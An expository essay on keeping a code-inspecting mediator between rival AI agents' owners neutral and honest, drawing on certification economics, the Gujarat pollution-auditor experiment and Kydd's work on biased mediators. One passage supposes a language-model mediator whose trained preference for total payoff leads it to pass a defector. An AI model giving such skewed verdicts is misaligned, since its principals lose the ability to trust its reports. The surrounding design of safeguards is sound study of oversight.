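The mediator is right 95% of the time for each owner. If it wrongly fails the second owner's compliant program, both owners lose the bargain, but if it wrongly passes the first owner's defector, only the second owner is harmed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, if an exploited agent loses 30, an honest first owner gains 0.90 per encounter on average, while an honest second owner loses 0.45. If the mediator instead wrongly passed 5% of each owner's defectors and wrongly failed 5% of each owner's compliant programs, its accuracy would be the same,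 but each honest owner would gain about 0.19 and so have a reason to use it.

A pass can be more reliable for one owner's agents than for another's even when the mediator's error rates are the same for both. If a tenth of the first owner's agents are defectors and half of the second owner's are, then with all error rates at 5%, a pass is right 99.4% of the time for the first owner and 95% for the second. The mediator could make passes equally reliable only by being stricter with the second owner's honest agents. Equal error rates are the better standard, because each owner can still combine the verdict with what they know about the other's record.

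### When the agreed condition favours one side

A rule against looking up market prices during a negotiation formally applies to both owners' agents, but it doesn't restrict an agent that never looks them up. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's bargaining example, banning a tool of this kind raised the total payoff but left the only owner who used it slightly worse off. A mediator that enforced this ban perfectly would still pass both tests of neutrality.

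Whether this counts as bias is debatable. The owners accepted the condition, and a mediator that rewrote it would be taking a side. But an owner who needs the bargain more may accept a condition that suits the other. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 to each owner, and giving up the tool costs the second owner 1.5. The second owner would still agree for a net gain of 0.5, while the first would gain 2. A payment of 0.75 from the first owner to the second would leave each with 1.25, but the prospect of payment gives the second owner a reason to exaggerate the cost. A mediator could confirm that the agent uses the tool, but not how much it is worth.

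Conditions that are easy to check may also be the most lopsided. A mediator can find a banned component by searching a file, but such a ban often affects only one side. A condition such as "does not exploit the other side's private messages" is more even-handed but much harder to verify. Requiring formal proof is also lopsided, because the requirement is easy to meet for a short conventional program and may be impossible to meet for a neural network.

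The owners can reduce the problem by agreeing on conditions before either has built its agents, when neither knows which techniques it will want. They can also trade bans, so that each gives up something it values. Neither method helps an owner with no bargaining power, and the mediator's code cannot correct that imbalance.

### A certifier that profits from revealing little

The mediator's operator may have interests too. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that examine sellers' goods and choose what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains.

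Suppose the values of goods are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the sellers know what their own goods are worth. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average, 0.5. Now a certifier offers to certify any good worth at least 0, which means all of them, for a fee just under 0.5. If everyone else has a certificate, buyers assume that a seller without one has a worthless good and offer nothing, so every seller pays the fee. Buyers learn nothing about quality and still pay 0.5, but almost all of it now goes to the certifier.

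The sellers pay to avoid suspicion, and an agent's owner can face the same pressure when refusing inspection suggests they have something to hide. If only one mediator is acceptable to both owners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could charge each owner almost all of the 2 that each gains by cooperating.

A bare verdict is not in itself a sign of such exploitation. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which give products a pass or fail, typically keep the exact test results confidential. Two owners with secrets want the same confidentiality from a mediator. They are safer than Lizzeri's sellers and buyers if they write the condition themselves and the mediator cannot weaken it. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, which suggests that owners should have several mediators to choose from.

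### What it takes to refuse a bribe

Competition can weaken a certifier's incentive to stay honest, because it reduces the future profits the certifier can expect. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, calculates how large those profits must be to keep a certifier honest. In the model, a new seller arrives each period with one good worth between 0 and 1, and buyers discover its true quality after buying it.

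1. An honest certifier charges a fee p and announces the exact quality. Sellers with goods worth at least 2p pay the fee. The others sell uncertified goods, which are worth p on average, so buyers pay p.
2. The certifier can instead sell a false certificate of top quality. A good with this certificate sells for 1, so a seller who would otherwise get p will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p.
3. Buyers discover the lie and never trust the certifier again.

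The certifier refuses the bribe if

δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ λ(1 − p).

The left side is the present value of all future honest business, and the right side is the value of the bribe to the certifier. The cost of an inspection is c, and δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The factor λ is at most 1 and allows for bribes that lose value in the transfer, such as a consulting contract instead of cash.

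If inspections cost nothing and bribes keep their full value, the most profitable honest fee is 0.25. The certifier then earns an average of 0.125 per period from honest business, while the bribe is 0.75, or six periods' profit, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.857. Raising the fee to 0.293 lowers this threshold to 0.854, because the higher fee increases what a seller gets without a certificate, and the seller will therefore pay less for a false one. When δ is between these two thresholds, only a fee above the monopoly price of 0.25 keeps the certifier honest.

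If two certifiers share the market equally at a fee of 0.25, the same bribe equals twelve periods' profit for each, and δ must be at least 0.923. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. This conflicts with the remedy in Lizzeri's model, which is competition. Competition makes certifiers reveal more, but it also reduces the future profit each one risks by taking a bribe.

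Strausz applies the argument to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which the United States passed after the accounting firm Andersen certified Enron's false accounts. The act separated auditing from consulting to make auditors harder to corrupt. Strausz warns that the separation may make them easier to corrupt, because it reduces the future income an honest auditor can expect.

The value at stake in an inspection can be much higher than the mediator's fee. If a false pass is worth 100 to a cheat and the mediator's operator earns 0.5 per inspection, the operator must expect at least 200 more inspections for it to be worth refusing a bribe of 100, even without discounting future fees. Reputation also deters dishonesty only if customers can discover it. A false pass may come to light when the agent defects, although a single case could be an innocent mistake. If the operator secretly sells an owner's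 code to the rival, the owner may never find out, so reputation is a weaker safeguard against leaks than against false verdicts.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is harder to corrupt if it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes that sellers will offer. A false top grade is worth more to a seller than a false pass that groups its product with average ones. A mediator that reports only a verdict gets some of this protection, but not much when nearly all the value lies in passing.

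### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more honest. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

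Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
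3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems directly.

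| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within limits | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

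Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

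Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that it had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. And random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

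### Payment when there are two customers

In Gujarat, the payer always wanted a lenient report. When two rival owners use a mediator, each wants leniency for their own agent and strictness for the other's. Splitting the bill equally doesn't balance these interests if one owner brings a thousand agents for inspection and the other brings one, because the mediator's future income then depends mostly on the larger customer.

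Credit ratings offer some evidence of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Assigning mediators at random addresses this problem because a large customer can't then take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome verdict. Splitting the fee equally doesn't prevent that.

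*Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) finds that certification works better when the seller initiates it than when the buyer does. A buyer uses it to inspect, while a seller uses it to signal quality they already know about. By the same reasoning, each owner should request the inspection of their own agent. The owner can do this without choosing the mediator, and the fee can come from a common fund.

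Who is punished for a false statement also matters. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, models organisations whose statements convince nobody unless a certifier approves them. In this model, making the organisations liable strongly deters false statements and increases trust. Making certifiers more liable can reduce trust if organisations need certification whatever it costs. Rivals who use deposits should therefore require one from the owner who submits an agent and a smaller one from the mediator's operator.

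### The case for a biased mediator

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a party may have good reason to believe only a mediator who is on its side, even though most people would want a mediator with no stake in the outcome. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Argentina's leader did not believe the warning, though it was true. In 1999 Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

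Suppose, for example, that the first party can demand either 60 or 40 points out of 100. A weak opponent will accept either demand, but a resolute one will fight rather than concede 60. A fight would win the first party 40 points on average, before subtracting its own losses from fighting, and the mediator would lose 30. The mediator has its own evidence about the opponent. The probability that the opponent is weak is 80% when this evidence points to weakness and 20% when it points to resolve.

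A mediator that cares only about preventing a fight will always say that the opponent is resolute, because the first party will then settle for 40. The first party knows this and ignores the advice. Now suppose the mediator also gains m for each point the first party gets.

- If the evidence points to weakness, telling the truth gains the mediator 0.8 × 20m = 16m on average and costs it 0.2 × 30 = 6. It tells the truth if m is at least 0.375.
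- If the evidence points to resolve, lying gains it 0.2 × 20m = 4m and costs it 0.8 × 30 = 24. It tells the truth if m is at most 6.

The first party can therefore believe a mediator that is moderately biased in its favour, but not one that is neutral or fanatical. According to a working-paper version, Kydd (2002), a resolute opponent might accept such a mediator because it wants someone the first party will believe, while a weak one might accept for fear that refusing would reveal its weakness. Credible advice can still raise the risk of war, because a first party that was already prepared to make a large concession may demand more when it hears that its opponent is weak.

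Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues find support for Kydd's argument in data on international disputes from 1816 to 2001, but they also identify ways unbiased mediators can become credible. For example, mediation succeeds more often when the mediator is a democracy or when the disputing states belong to more of the same international organisations.

An unbiased mediator might also tell the truth to protect its reputation and future business, as in Strausz's model. Kydd points out that this is difficult when nobody can check the advice afterwards. For example, if the first party settles for 40 and the opponent accepts, nobody learns whether the opponent would also have accepted 60.

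The argument also changes when the mediator's task is to build trust between two parties, which is closer to what a code-inspecting mediator does. In a later model, Kydd (2006) finds that mediators who favour one side or want only cooperation are ineffective at building trust. To succeed in a single encounter, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not lose too much from conflict. A mediator that cares about its reputation for honesty can build trust despite a limited amount of bias or indifference.

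Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, examine the mediator's sources of information rather than its preferences. Kydd's mediator has evidence that the parties lack. Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator that knows only what the disputants choose to tell it about matters such as their resolve can achieve nothing they couldn't achieve by talking directly, whatever its bias. They also analyzed past disputes and found no significant effect from mediators of this kind. A mediator that reads code meets their requirement for independent information, because it doesn't have to take the owners' word for how their agents behave.

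### Whether the argument applies to a program

Kydd's neutral mediator is not credible because it can decide what to say after seeing the evidence, which a program with fixed rules cannot do. If both owners have read the rules and confirmed that the enclave runs them, they don't need to consider the mediator's motives. Kydd acknowledges that some theorists study a mediator that simply follows a plan, but calls it an "automaton" and sets it aside as unrealistic in international relations. Such a plan must sometimes let talks fail, as in Hörner and colleagues' model, and a program would carry it out where a diplomat who wants peace would not.

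The problem returns if the mediator is a language model whose preferences nobody can read from its weights. Suppose its training has taught it to favour the verdict that gives the parties the largest total payoff, and it inspects a compliant program and a defector. A "no" leaves both owners with 0, while a "yes" gives the defector's owner 3 and the other −1, a total of 2, so the model would pass the defector. Owners who suspected such a preference would have to ignore every "yes", as Kydd's first party ignores a mediator that only wants peace.

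Owners who can't agree on a neutral model could use two partisan inspectors. Each owner chooses one to examine the other's agent, and the enclave announces "yes" only if both approve. Each owner thus picks the inspector whose false passes would hurt them. The arrangement treats the parties alike even though neither inspector is neutral. However, if each inspector independently fails 10% of compliant agents by mistake, 19% of pairs in which both agents comply would lose their deal.

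An owner could also abuse this arrangement by choosing an inspector that returns "no" whenever the rival's code contains some secret feature. Both owners therefore have to approve both inspectors in advance, which is easy if the inspectors are short programs but hard if they are language models. The measured tendency of AI judges to favour related models does less harm here, because each owner would choose a model with no ties to the rival's agent.

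### Safeguards in software and the people behind them

Software can enforce some of the Gujarat reforms more strictly than the researchers could, but others still depend on people. An attestation can show that the mediator ran the whole inspection, whereas the colleges had to revisit plants to check whether auditors' readings were genuine.

| Safeguard | What software can do | What people still have to do |
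|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Prove that the mediator runs the program both owners approved | Judge whether the condition is fair and revise it |
| Planted test cases | Hide which submissions are tests | Write tests that resemble both owners' agents and publish the results |
| Random choice among mediators | Make a draw that neither owner controls | Decide which mediators belong in the pool |
| Shared payment | Lock in a flat fee and release it whatever the verdict | Set an adequate fee and detect payments on the side |
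| Penalties | Hold deposits and pay them out under agreed rules | Decide whether a false pass was a mistake or a fraud |

Planted tests can measure both kinds of neutrality. For the swap test, a tester submits the same programs under each owner's name. To measure error rates, the tester needs defectors and compliant programs written in each owner's style. If the mediator passes 10% of the first owner's defectors, planting 50 of them gives a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false pass. The first owner could write such defectors best but has no reason to report that they pass, so an independent tester has to do the testing, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Both owners have to trust that tester with examples of their style.

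Two owners can draw a mediator at random from a pool without a trusted official. Each owner commits to a secret number by publishing its hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which mediator inspects the agents. An owner who dislikes the result could refuse to reveal their number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a "no".

The pool of certifiers must be small enough for its fees to keep each member honest. In the example from Strausz's model, a bribe is worth six periods' profit to a single certifier. If ten certifiers share the work, the same bribe is worth 60 periods' profit to each, and the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.984. If the mediator is a program, the people who write its updates can still be bribed. The agents' owners can pay higher fees to make honesty worthwhile for those people, or inspect each update before accepting it.

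A flat fee removes the reward for a favourable verdict, but the operator still has a reason to save effort. If the operator pays for the computing, "could not decide" may be the cheapest result to produce. The rules should set the minimum work the mediator must do before it returns that result, and the attestation can confirm that the mediator did this work.

Software also cannot make anyone act on what it finds. Before the experiment, Gujarat's rules already allowed the regulator to remove dishonest auditors and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the auditors' reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, and its review of them was mostly a formality.
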